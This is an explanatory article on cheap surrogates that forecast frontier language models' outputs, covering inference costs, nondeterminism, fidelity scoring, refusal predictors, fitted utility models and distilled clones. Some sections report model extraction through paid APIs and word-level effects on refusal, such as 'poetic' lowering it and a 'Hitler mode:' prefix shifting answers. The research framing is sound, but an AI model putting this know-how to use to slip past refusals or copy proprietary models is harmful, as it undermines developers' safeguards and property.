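# Cheap surrogate predictors of frontier model behavior

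## What a cheap predictor is and how its accuracy is scored

A cheap surrogate predictor is a small model or formula that forecasts what a large language model will do, for much less money than running the large model. A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text (the prompt) and writes a continuation. The strongest ones, called frontier models, answer questions, write software and operate computers. The model being forecast is the *target model*, and the predictor is the *surrogate*. People build surrogates to learn how a target behaves on far more inputs than they can afford to run, or to prepare for an agent's next step before the agent takes it.

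Researchers disagree about how much a cheap predictor can do. Some think that a target model's choices can largely be predicted from the prompt. Others train a copy on the target's recorded answers and use the copy in its place. A third group argues that the target is the best predictor of its own behavior, and a fourth still runs the target but uses cheap models to choose which inputs to run. All of them report accuracies, but those numbers mean little unless the reader knows what counted as a match and how predictable the target was to begin with.

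### What a run costs

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a fragment of text, about four characters on average), and each token takes a full pass through the network. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so they can generate thousands of tokens for a one-letter reply, and the customer pays for them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says the company bills thinking tokens as output and users cannot switch thinking off in Claude Fable 5.2, its top public model. In Anthropic's tests, a line in the prompt asking for a direct answer did not stop the thinking at medium effort or above.

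Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. At these prices, a 1,000-token question with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and answer costs 0.8 cents for input and 8 cents for output. The total is 8.8 cents per question, or $88,000 for a million such questions. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, costs one-eightieth as much per token.

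Predicting the target's choice without running it means committing to a forecast for an input before that input is sent, or sent again, to the target. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) defines this task precisely. One run of the target M yields a record (P, R, A) of the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer. A forecasting problem specifies a set of related prompts P′ and a statistic b(M, P, A) of the target's answers to them, which the forecaster must estimate without running M on any P′. If P′ is just P again, b is the probability that another run ends in the same answer. The forecaster estimates a statistic of a distribution because a language model does not have one fixed answer to a prompt.

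### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

At every step the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always produces the same output.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) showed that, in practice, a model can respond differently to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace was then given as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses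 and "New York City" in the other 8, and the responses diverged further after that.

This happens because computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the chip splits up its sums. A reply therefore depends very slightly on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the low-level arithmetic to add in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. The fix also made the model slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 seconds with the faster of the lab's two fixed versions.

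*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that, besides batch size, the number and version of the graphics chips also change responses. The effect is largest in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different chain of thought. The amount of variation also differs between models. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero and measured a distinct-output fraction of about 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B, both small and now old models. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

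*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, cites earlier work in which repeated runs at nominally fixed settings changed task accuracy by only a few points, again most for reasoning models. At temperature zero, the remaining variation comes from the few items where a model gives two options nearly equal probability. Ordinary sampling can change the answer to any item where the model gives some probability to more than one option.

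Some of the most capable models don't let users set the temperature to zero, so anyone forecasting their output is forecasting a random draw. Anthropic tells users of Fable 5.2 to leave the temperature setting out of their requests. For its predecessor, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* model card lists 1.0 or no value as the only accepted options.

### What the predictor gets to see

A predictor given the least information has only the new prompt, so it must base its prediction on the wording of the question, the options and their order.

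A predictor has more information if it is given a record of past input-output pairs, which are prompts the target has already answered, together with the answers. Anyone with *black-box access*, which means seeing only the target's inputs and outputs (usually through a paid programming interface, or API), can buy such a record one query at a time and train a surrogate on it. Training a small student model on a larger teacher's outputs is called *distillation*, and training a model to reproduce another agent's recorded choices is called *behavior cloning*.

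Some predictors read one run of the target on the input in question, including the reasoning if the provider shows it. This requires running the target once, so the useful forecasts are about other runs, for instance whether the target would repeat its answer or would change it if one sentence of the prompt were removed.

The fullest kind of access is to the target's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. With the weights, a researcher can look at the target's internal activity while it processes a prompt, or start the surrogate as a copy of the target. Companies that sell closed models don't release the weights, but anyone can do both with an open-weight model.

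A predictor can combine these kinds of access, and it may need one kind during training and another when it makes a forecast. A surrogate that reads only the prompt will usually have learned its rules from past pairs. Levy and colleagues' forecaster starts from the target's weights, trains on many recorded runs, and then reads one new run per forecast. This was possible because the targets were small open models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B. An outsider could not do the same with Fable 5.2, because its weights are closed and Anthropic shows users its reasoning in summarized form.

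### What there is to predict

One can try to predict the exact text of a reply, a property of the answer, a discrete choice or action, or a rate over many prompts. Some of these are much harder to predict than others. In the Feynman experiment, accuracy on the same runs of the same model depends heavily on the matching rule. The most common full text appeared 78 times in 1,000, so no single guess at the exact text could have been right more than 7.8% of the time. A guess that the reply would give the birthplace as "Queens, New York" would have been right 99.2% of the time. If the rule also accepted "New York City", which includes Queens, the score would rise to 100%.

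Discrete choices are the easiest to score. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) used multiple-choice tests for this reason. Each answer is a single letter, so nobody has to judge whether two answers are the same. Free text requires a rule for deciding that. Levy and colleagues extract the final answer from each run and count two runs as the same if those answers match, even if the reasoning differs. For an agent that uses tools, the choice is its next action, and the rule has to specify whether the same tool with slightly different instructions counts as a correct prediction.

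A rate is the share of prompts on which the target does something, such as refusing or picking the first option. Rates can hold steady while individual outputs change. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 software requirements. Overall success stayed close to 96% each time, but only 33 of the 43 requirements got the same number of valid test cases in all three runs, and even those test cases could differ in content. A correct forecast of a rate can also be useless for predicting single cases. Someone who knows only that a target refuses 5% of requests cannot name one request that it will refuse.

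Sampling at temperature zero is a poor way to estimate how often a model gives an answer at its normal temperature. If a target model picks option A 70% of the time on every prompt at its normal setting, it would pick A almost every time at temperature zero, and a researcher would record a rate near 100%. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a related true-or-false example worked out by Miller, in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 tripled the variance of the estimate, from 1/12 to 1/4.

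### Fidelity, baseline and noise ceiling

*Fidelity*, or agreement, is how often the surrogate's output matches the target's, whether or not the target is right. *Task accuracy* is how often a model gives the correct answer. People easily confuse the two because their values are similar on questions the target usually gets right.

*Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019), an early study of copying language models through an API, reports task accuracy separately from fidelity, the share of questions on which the copy agrees with the target. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the target was right 76.1% of the time. One copy was right 66.8% of the time and agreed with the target on 72.5% of questions. Given the two accuracies alone, the agreement could have been anywhere from about 43% to 91%, depending on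 how often the two models erred on the same questions. A list of the correct answers would have had a task accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 76.1%.

The more accurate the target is, the harder it is for a surrogate to predict its answers better than a list of the correct answers does. On a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the target model used by Krishna and colleagues scored 93.1%, so the correct answers alone would have predicted its answers 93.1% of the time. Their best copy agreed with the target on 94.9%, only 1.8 points more, and most of that agreement came from both models being right about the same sentences. To show that it has learned something specific to the target, a surrogate has to predict the target's errors.

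The *majority baseline* is the score from always guessing the target's most common response. If a target answers "yes" to 90% of questions, then a surrogate with 91% fidelity has learned next to nothing. Krishna and colleagues mention that 62.1% of the BoolQ questions have the same correct answer, which puts the 66.8% task accuracy of the copy in a much less flattering light. (Strictly, that is the baseline for task accuracy. The baseline for fidelity comes from counting the target's responses rather than the correct ones.)

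The *noise ceiling* is the best score any predictor can reach when the target answers the same prompt differently on different runs. Suppose a target answers A, B or C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The best fixed guess is A, which is right 70% of the time. Knowing more about the target can't improve that score, because the remaining errors come from random variation between runs.

Now suppose that someone owns a perfect copy of this target and runs it once to make the forecast. Both draws are random and independent, so they match with probability

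0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54.

The perfect copy scores 54%, which is lower than the 70% scored by always predicting "A". In general, the chance that two independent runs match is the sum of the squared probabilities of each answer, which can never exceed the largest single probability. The owner of the copy can close the gap by running it many times and predicting its most common answer, but this takes many times the compute. A published fidelity of 54% is therefore not enough to tell whether a surrogate is bad or is a perfect copy that was sampled only once.

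If a target model picks A with probability 0.9 in 60 two-way choices and B with probability 0.9 in another 40, it picks A 58% of the time overall. Always guessing A therefore scores 58%, which is the majority baseline. A predictor that guesses the more likely option in each case reaches the ceiling of 90%. One run of a perfect copy of the target matches it 82% of the time (0.81 + 0.01). A surrogate with 82% fidelity covers 24 of the 32 points between baseline and ceiling, or three quarters of the possible improvement. If the baseline were 80%, the same fidelity would be a trivial result.

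Estimating the ceiling requires repeated runs of the target, and estimates from only a few runs tend to be too high. If a target is split 50–50 between two answers, the more common answer in a set of ten runs will have an average share of about 62%. Levy and colleagues ran their target ten times per prompt and labeled each run with the fraction of the prompt's other valid runs that reached the same answer. For the target with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, those labels average 0.54 over many prompts, which is the probability that two independent runs agree. Individual labels are imprecise, with a standard error of about 15 points when there are nine other runs and the true value is 70%.

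The fidelity a predictor needs depends on its use. A forecast that only decides which answers a human reviews can be wrong fairly often. In Newcomb's problem, where a predictor forecasts an agent's choice, the payoffs determine the minimum fidelity.

### When a surrogate pays for itself

A surrogate costs money before it saves any. Somebody has to run the target on a set of prompts to get labels and then train on them. If F is that fixed cost, c_T the cost of one run of the target and c_S the cost of one forecast, the surrogate breaks even after

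N = F / (c_T − c_S)

predictions.

The Fable 5.2 question above costs 8.8 cents a run. A surrogate could be trained on 10,000 labeled prompts by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini, an older small model. OpenAI charges $5 per million training tokens, then $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens to use the tuned model. One training pass over about 10 million tokens costs $50.50. A forecast with 1,000 input tokens and ten output tokens costs 0.08 cents, so each forecast that replaces a run saves 8.72 cents. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new customers, so a newcomer would train an open-weight model on rented chips instead. Levy and colleagues needed four H200 chips for under 24 hours.

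| Labeling of the 10,000 prompts | Fixed cost | Predictions to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, standard price | $930.50 | about 10,700 |
| One run each, half-price batch service | $490.50 | about 5,600 |
| Ten runs each, standard price | $8,850.50 | about 101,500 |
| Ten runs each, half-price batch service | $4,450.50 | about 51,100 |

Labeling accounts for nearly all of the fixed cost, and training for very little. Because the surrogate costs almost nothing to run, the break-even point at standard prices is close to the number of labeling runs, so someone who pays for 10,000 runs of the target must avoid about 10,000 runs to recover the money. Using better labels, or more of them, raises the break-even point in proportion to the labeling cost. On BoolQ, Krishna and colleagues had to raise their estimated bill from $5.42 to $516 to lift agreement from 72.5% to 84.7%.

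The target model's price matters most, and cheap models are barely worth predicting. With Haiku 5.5 as the target and the same token counts, a run costs 0.11 cents, a forecast saves less than 0.03 cents, and the predictor breaks even only after about 229,000 predictions.

The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes, which in many uses would be the largest cost. At 90% fidelity one forecast in ten is wrong, so if a wrong forecast does more than about 87 cents of damage, the surrogate in this example loses money however many predictions it makes. The labels also describe only one version of one model. According to Anthropic's guide, Fable 5.1 usually obeyed a request to answer without deliberating, but Fable 5.2 does not at medium effort and above. A surrogate trained on the older model's answers would need at least a new check after the upgrade, and perhaps new labels, which would restart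 the count to N.

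## The view that choices can be learned from the prompt alone

The surrogate that needs the least compute reads only the prompt. The argument that this is enough starts from how developers train models. After a network learns to continue text, its developer trains it on sample requests with suitable replies, and on ratings of its own answers, until its behavior follows a policy. Much of that policy concerns what users ask for. For example, the model should explain how vaccines work but refuse to help with nerve gas. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) point out that this training implicitly teaches the model a function that takes the developer's instructions and the user's messages and returns whether to refuse. A small classifier could learn the same function from labeled examples without needing the target's other abilities, since recognizing a request for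 malware is much easier than writing malware.

Rounding aside, a model with fixed weights computes its answer probabilities from the prompt alone, so the model itself is a perfect prompt-only predictor. The dispute is over whether a small model can learn a good approximation from a practical number of labels, and whether that approximation stays accurate on new kinds of prompts.

### Predicting ChatGPT's refusals

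In an early test, *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) sent ChatGPT 985 questions from Quora, 700 requests about American politicians built from eight templates, and 21 prompts based on a newspaper article, then labeled all 1,706 responses by hand. They had expected each response to be either a refusal or an answer, but found a continuum. ChatGPT rejected 346 prompts outright. In 215 cases it answered a related but more acceptable question, in 61 it contradicted a premise of the prompt, and in 24 it disowned the answer it gave or lectured the user. Reuter and Schulze counted all of these as refusals, which gave a refusal rate of 38%, compared with 20% for outright rejections alone.

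They then trained two classifiers. The first identifies whether a ChatGPT response is a refusal. Its best version, a fine-tuned copy of Google's small language model BERT, was right 96.5% of the time. This classifier doesn't forecast refusals, since it needs ChatGPT's response, where phrases like "sorry", "cannot" and "AI language model" indicate a refusal. Reuter and Schulze used it to automatically label ChatGPT's responses to another 10,000 Quora questions, then trained the second classifier on those labels to predict refusal from the question alone. On the 985 hand-labeled questions, this predictor scored 75.9%. A logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word and short phrase, scored 73.9%.

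Reuter and Schulze give no majority baseline for the 76%, but it can be calculated from their other figures. Quora had marked some questions as insincere, meaning that the writer wanted to shock or to state an opinion. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the 400 sincere questions in the sample and 53% of the 600 insincere ones, or about 690 of the 1,000. Always guessing "complies" would therefore have scored about 69%, seven points below BERT. Knowing Quora's label would not have improved the guess, because ChatGPT complied with most questions of both kinds.

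The words that best predicted refusal were "trump", plural names of groups such as "girls", "men", "indians" and "muslims", and insults such as "stupid". Questions containing "what are" usually got an answer. These patterns make sense but are coarse, and changing one word could reverse the outcome. For example, ChatGPT refused to tell a joke about women but told one about men.

Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because ChatGPT sampled its responses. Reuter and Schulze doubted that they had reached the highest accuracy this randomness allowed, and suggested sending each prompt several times and predicting the probability of refusal. Some training labels were also wrong because the recognizer made mistakes.

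### Refusal predictors since 2025

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives a better idea of how well a simple rule can predict refusals. It rated the responses of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, to 11,000 prompts. The model refused 32.0% of them. It answered 37.3% of the harmful prompts and refused 1.2% of the harmless ones, which implies that about half of the prompts were harmful. Predicting that the model would refuse exactly the harmful prompts would have been right about 81% of the time, against 68% for always predicting that it complies. Nearly all the errors would be harmful requests that the model answered, so the rule is no use to a safety tester who wants to know which dangerous requests will get through.

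*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied refusals that stem from missing knowledge in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. On 549 questions, the model either admitted it didn't know the answer or made one up, and it made one up 73.2% of the time. A logistic regression on the words of the question predicted which it would do with 82.0% accuracy, compared with 89.4% for a classifier that read the model's internal state. Sampling noise can't explain the errors, since Kazei ran the model at temperature zero. The test was somewhat artificial, though, because it left out the 235 questions that the model answered correctly, and a real forecaster would not know in advance which those were.

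All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and nearly all such questions mention a year. Within that group, the majority baseline scored lower, and predictions from the prompt's words beat it by a wider margin.

| Source | Target and test set | Prompt-only predictor | Majority baseline | Score | Share of the gap to 100% closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
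| Reuter and Schulze | ChatGPT, 985 Quora questions | Fine-tuned BERT | about 69% | 75.9% | 22% |
| *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* | Llama 3.2 3B, 11,000 prompts | Harmful or harmless | 68.0% | about 81% | 40% |
| Kazei | Qwen3-1.7B, 549 questions it failed | Word frequencies | 73.2% | 82.0% | 33% |
| Kazei | The 393 of these about later events | Word frequencies | 62.6% | 77.4% | 40% |

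A target model's predictability depends heavily on its training. In Kazei's test, Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen3-1.7B refused about a third of those it failed. Always guessing "refuses" on such questions would be almost perfect for Llama and wrong most of the time for Qwen. This fits the argument from policy, since even a trivial predictor works where a developer has trained a firm habit.

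Single words also have regular effects. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) studied eight open models and first found a pattern of internal activity that goes with refusal. For one model, Qwen3.5-4B, they then appended each of 71,583 words to a set of prompts and measured how far the word shifted the model's activity along that pattern. This gave them a table with one number per word, and they made similar tables for the other seven models. Building a table requires the model's weights, but afterwards anyone can look up a word without running the model.

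To test the tables, Zhang and colleagues appended 40 words to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. The rank correlation between a word's place in the model's own table and its effect on refusal was between 0.54 and 0.96, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. Words such as "poetic" and "whimsical" lowered refusal, whereas sexual terms and slurs raised it. The researchers also picked 24 words that they expected to reassure the model, for example by suggesting an educational purpose or official authorization. None of the six groups of these words lowered refusal. Finding these regularities therefore required measuring the target model, because reading the policy would not have revealed them.

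The tables rank average effects and don't predict responses to individual prompts. The ranking also depends on the prompts used to build it. For Qwen3.5-4B, a table built on harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with one built on harmless prompts that it almost always answers. The word "bomb" was at the 97th percentile in the first table and the 70th in the second. Text unrelated to the subject of a request also matters. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), models asked to judge offensiveness tended to refuse more often when the instructions did not force them to answer.

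Reasoning models add a difficulty that better classifiers can't remove. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, examined four open models of this kind. Holding one reasoning trace fixed greatly reduced the variation in whether the model refused. Much of the variation between runs therefore comes from which trace the model happens to sample, and a predictor that sees only the prompt can't know that. On such prompts it can at best forecast how often the model refuses. (Asking the target whether it would refuse, as in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026), is a different method, because it runs the target.)

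### Utility models of stated preferences

The argument from regularity applies to preferences too. If a model's choices between outcomes follow a consistent ranking, a researcher can give each outcome a number and predict any choice by comparing the numbers of the two outcomes. This saves many queries, because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently language models choose between outcomes. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". In each prompt, they showed the model two outcomes and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, then calculated how often the model chose each outcome in a pair.

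They fitted these proportions with a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution, with a mean μ for how much the target values the outcome and a standard deviation σ for how much that value varies between draws. The target prefers x to y whenever the draw for x is higher. If the draws are independent, the difference between them is also normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². Therefore

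P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose x has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.6, and y has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.8. The difference in means is 0.8, and the square root of 0.36 + 0.64 is 1, so the formula predicts that the target picks x with probability Φ(0.8), or about 79% of the time. Doubling both standard deviations lowers the prediction to Φ(0.4), or about 66%. To fit the model, a computer adjusts all the means and standard deviations until the predicted proportions are as close as possible to the observed ones.

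Mazeika and colleagues measured fit by checking whether the formula and the target favored the same option in each test pair. In the example, the formula counts as correct if the target picks x in most runs, even though it would match a single run only 79% of the time. This scoring removes most of the sampling noise, so these accuracies can't be compared with agreement on single runs. The baseline for a pair shown in both orders is about 50%.

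Across 23 models, the fit improved steadily with scale. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, a pattern that no set of fixed numbers can reproduce. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. For this kind of choice, a simple formula therefore predicts larger models better than smaller ones.

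Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, obtained a similar result with GPT-5.1, a frontier model of late 2025. Autenrieth wrote 144 scenarios of an AI teaching a student and asked GPT-5.1 about all 10,296 pairs ten times each. The fitted formula agreed with the model's more frequent choice on 92.79% of pairs. Many pairs were probably easy, since a third of the scenarios followed a teaching principle and another third contradicted one.

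Averaging over the two orders also hides the effect of option order, which a forecaster might want to know. If a target always picks the option listed first, the utility model gives each option a 50% probability, even though anyone who saw the prompt could predict the choice with certainty.

### Whether stated preferences predict behavior

A utility model would be much more useful if it also predicted what a target does outside such questionnaires. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that it does. When they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. However, these answers are still stated choices and have no consequences in the task.

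*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether preferences affect the quality of a model's work. It fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, in four domains: political policies, and lives saved grouped by religion, by country and by animal species. All 28 fits passed the paper's threshold of 0.85 accuracy on held-out pairs, with a mean of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. The fitted utilities are very good surrogates by the standards of the refusal predictors.

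The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese text into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman made pairs of prompts that differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models compared the two texts without seeing the promise. If the preferences worked as incentives, the text written for the preferred outcome should have won more often.

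Over 8,400 pairs, it won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Wider gaps in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

The panel could detect better work. When Zhou and Ackerman added a line urging the model to do its best, the resulting text won 76.8% of the time, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Promising to fund something harmful made the texts worse, and they won 40.5% of the time against texts written with no promise.

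This result counts against utility models more than against prediction from prompts. Someone guessing which of two texts the panel would prefer could have been right about 77% of the time by checking which prompt contained the line about effort. The prompt held useful information about the quality of the work, but fitted preferences were the wrong way to extract it. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the latest frontier models because of cost, so a larger model might still behave differently.

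Other work suggests that the gap depends on the behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted a model's donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to questionnaire answers and used them to predict choices in the final round of games, where there is nothing left to plan for. Predictions of the model's own monetary payoff differed most consistently from what happened, while errors about the partner's payoff and the environment varied by game and model. The title of *Mind the Gap: How Elicitation Protocols Shape the Stated-Revealed Preference Gap in Language Models* (2026) indicates that the way researchers ask about preferences also matters.

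### Predicting from the most similar stored question

A third kind of prompt-only predictor needs no training on the target's answers. It stores questions the target has already answered, finds the ones most similar to a new question, and predicts a similar answer. Ho tried this in *Measuring Predictability of Persona Evaluations*, using yes-or-no questions about whether a model would make a statement such as "It's important to be kind to others". The questions covered nine traits, including agreeableness, appetite for risk and political leaning.

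Ho used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Near-paraphrases have a similarity score close to 1. To predict the target's log-probability for an answer, Ho averaged the target's log-probabilities on the one, three or five most similar stored statements, weighting closer matches more heavily. Ho measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual values, which is not a fidelity and has no majority baseline.

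The correlations were high across models of many sizes, but the stored set contained statements that nearly repeated the one to be predicted. Ho therefore ignored all neighbors with a similarity above 0.9. Correlations that had been above 0.85 fell by only about 0.02, while those that had been below 0.7 fell by about 0.10. With a cap of 0.8, correlations were about 0.20 lower than without a cap. For every target except one, the method still beat using another model's answers as the forecast. Stored answers can evidently predict more than reworded copies of the same question.

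Then Ho put the words "Hitler mode:" in front of every question. Many models answered very differently, and for most models, the stored answers to ordinary questions became poor predictors of the new answers. For some traits, especially agreeableness, the correlation turned negative, so reversing the predictions would have improved them. The average similarity to the nearest stored question fell from about 0.9 to about 0.7.

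This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a predictor learned from and those it receives in use. The stored answers still accurately recorded how the model responds to ordinary questions, but none of them involved the prefix, so they held no information about its effect. A predictor can abstain or call the real model when similarity drops. But the drop shows only that the input is unfamiliar, and the old predictions may still be right. On questions about whether the model wants to keep its goals, the same prefix changed the answers little, and the old predictions remained mostly accurate.

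Prediction accuracy recovered when Ho stored answers to questions that also had the prefix and measured similarity by the activity in the target's input layer. This fix requires access to the target's weights, and someone must have thought of the prefix beforehand and paid to run the target with it.

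## The view that a cloned or distilled model can stand in for the original

Ho's stored answers became poor predictions once a prefix changed how the targets behaved. A language model trained on the same answers might do better, because its earlier training already lets it process text and partly predict how an instruction to play a role changes a reply. People who favor cloning therefore collect the target's answers through its API, fine-tune a smaller model on them, and run new prompts on the copy instead of the original.

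A clone is also more flexible than a classifier. Reuter and Schulze's predictor could only predict whether ChatGPT would refuse, whereas a clone produces the same kind of output as the target, such as a letter, a score or a paragraph. The clone's owner can run it on a million prompts for little money, or many times on one prompt to estimate how often the target would give each answer. The small draft models that guess an agent's next action are often trained the same way.

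A copied model can score nearly as well as the original on a task, but such scores don't measure how closely its answers match the original's, which is what a forecaster needs to know. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation*, copied a commercial model with 175 billion parameters (weights) into one with 8 billion. Within a given domain, the copy did about as well as the original at turning data into text, and scored at most three points lower on translation and question answering.

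### How a clone learns

The owner gathers prompts like the ones to be forecast, sends each to the target and records the reply. Some of these pairs go into a test set. The student, a small pretrained model, then reads each remaining prompt x and assigns a probability to the reply y that the target gave. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

L = −log P(y | x),

averaged over all pairs. If the student gives the target's reply a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. After several passes through the data, the owner measures the clone's fidelity on the test prompts.

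A student learns more from each prompt if it can see the target's probabilities. If a target answers A, B or C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, one recorded run shows a single letter, and estimating the three numbers well would take hundreds of runs. Outsiders rarely get these probabilities for the best models. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) report in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the Claude and GPT-5 families don't show users any. Losing them may matter little to a forecaster who only wants the most likely answer. When Krishna and colleagues trained copies on the target's chosen labels alone, without probabilities, agreement fell from 94.9% to 94.2% on film reviews and rose from 72.5% to 73.0% on BoolQ.

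Liang and colleagues argue that, with enough samples, a student whose loss falls to zero will approach the target's own distribution. This is the theoretical case for cloning, but it requires a very large number of samples. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts, so a student has to generalize from a tiny fraction of them. Liang and colleagues warn that a student trained on too few prompts can memorize particular responses and do badly on unseen prompts.

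### Why equal accuracy does not mean equal choices

Suppose a target and its clone each answer 90% of a set of two-option questions correctly. If they get the same questions wrong, they agree on every question. If they never get the same question wrong, they agree on 80%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%.

In general, let e₁ and e₂ be the two error rates and b the share of questions that both models get wrong. With only two options, two wrong answers are the same answer, so

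agreement = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2b.

Two models' accuracy scores show how often each is wrong, but not how often both are wrong on the same question. Agreement is usually lower with four answer options than with two, because the models can choose different wrong answers.

One can also solve the formula for b from the accuracies and agreement that Krishna and colleagues published in 2019, and then use b to calculate the share of the target's errors that the copy repeated.

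| Test and number of queries | Target accuracy | Copy accuracy | Agreement | Agreement if errors were independent | Target's errors repeated by the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 67,349 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% | 85.7% | 75% |
| BoolQ, 9,427 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 72.5% | 58.8% | 62% |
| BoolQ, 471,350 | 76.1% | 72.7% | 84.7% | 61.8% | 75% |

The copies repeated far more of the target's errors than independent models would have. This doesn't prove that they learned those errors from the target. Some film reviews are ambiguous enough to mislead almost any model, and both networks started from the same pretrained BERT. On BoolQ, a copy that always gave the more common answer would match the target every time the target wrongly gave that answer.

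Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, use a control that separates these explanations. They train a second student in the same way but from a different, independently trained teacher, and measure how often it agrees with the original teacher. If the second student agrees as often as the original teacher's own student does, the first student's agreement comes from general competence and not from anything specific to its teacher. Anyone who reports a clone's fidelity could run this check, though it requires labels from another model.

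### Students that fail to match their teachers

Stanton and colleagues also tested whether student image classifiers can copy their teachers when both have the same architecture, so that a perfect match is possible. With a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the student reached over 99% agreement with its teacher once it had enough examples.

With a larger network that sorts pictures into 100 categories, more training images raised the student's agreement with its teacher only modestly, and it stayed far below 99%. When the training set was small, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which can only happen if it failed to copy the teacher. As agreement rose, the student's accuracy fell, so a forecaster who picked the most accurate student would have picked a worse copy.

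Stanton and colleagues investigated why students fail to reproduce their teachers. Making the student larger barely helped when the teacher was a group of networks, and the problem also appeared with other architectures and in a test on film reviews. They concluded that a key reason was optimization, meaning that training does not find the weights that would reproduce the teacher, even though such weights exist. Collecting more of the target's answers would not fix this problem.

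Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty found a similar gap in language models in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025). They distilled larger Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models into students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 19 sets of reasoning and instruction-following tasks. Distillation raised the smallest Qwen student's performance on math problems by 10.4%, but the largest student's by 0.2%.

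The students' accuracy was mostly unrelated to how often they agreed with their teachers. On two of the six math tests, the rank correlation was clearly negative (−0.63 and −0.37), so the more accurate students tended to agree with their teachers less. Ramesh and colleagues also found no reliable link between a student's accuracy and how closely the wording of its reasoning matched its teacher's, so a student can learn to get the right answer from a teacher without learning to reason like it.

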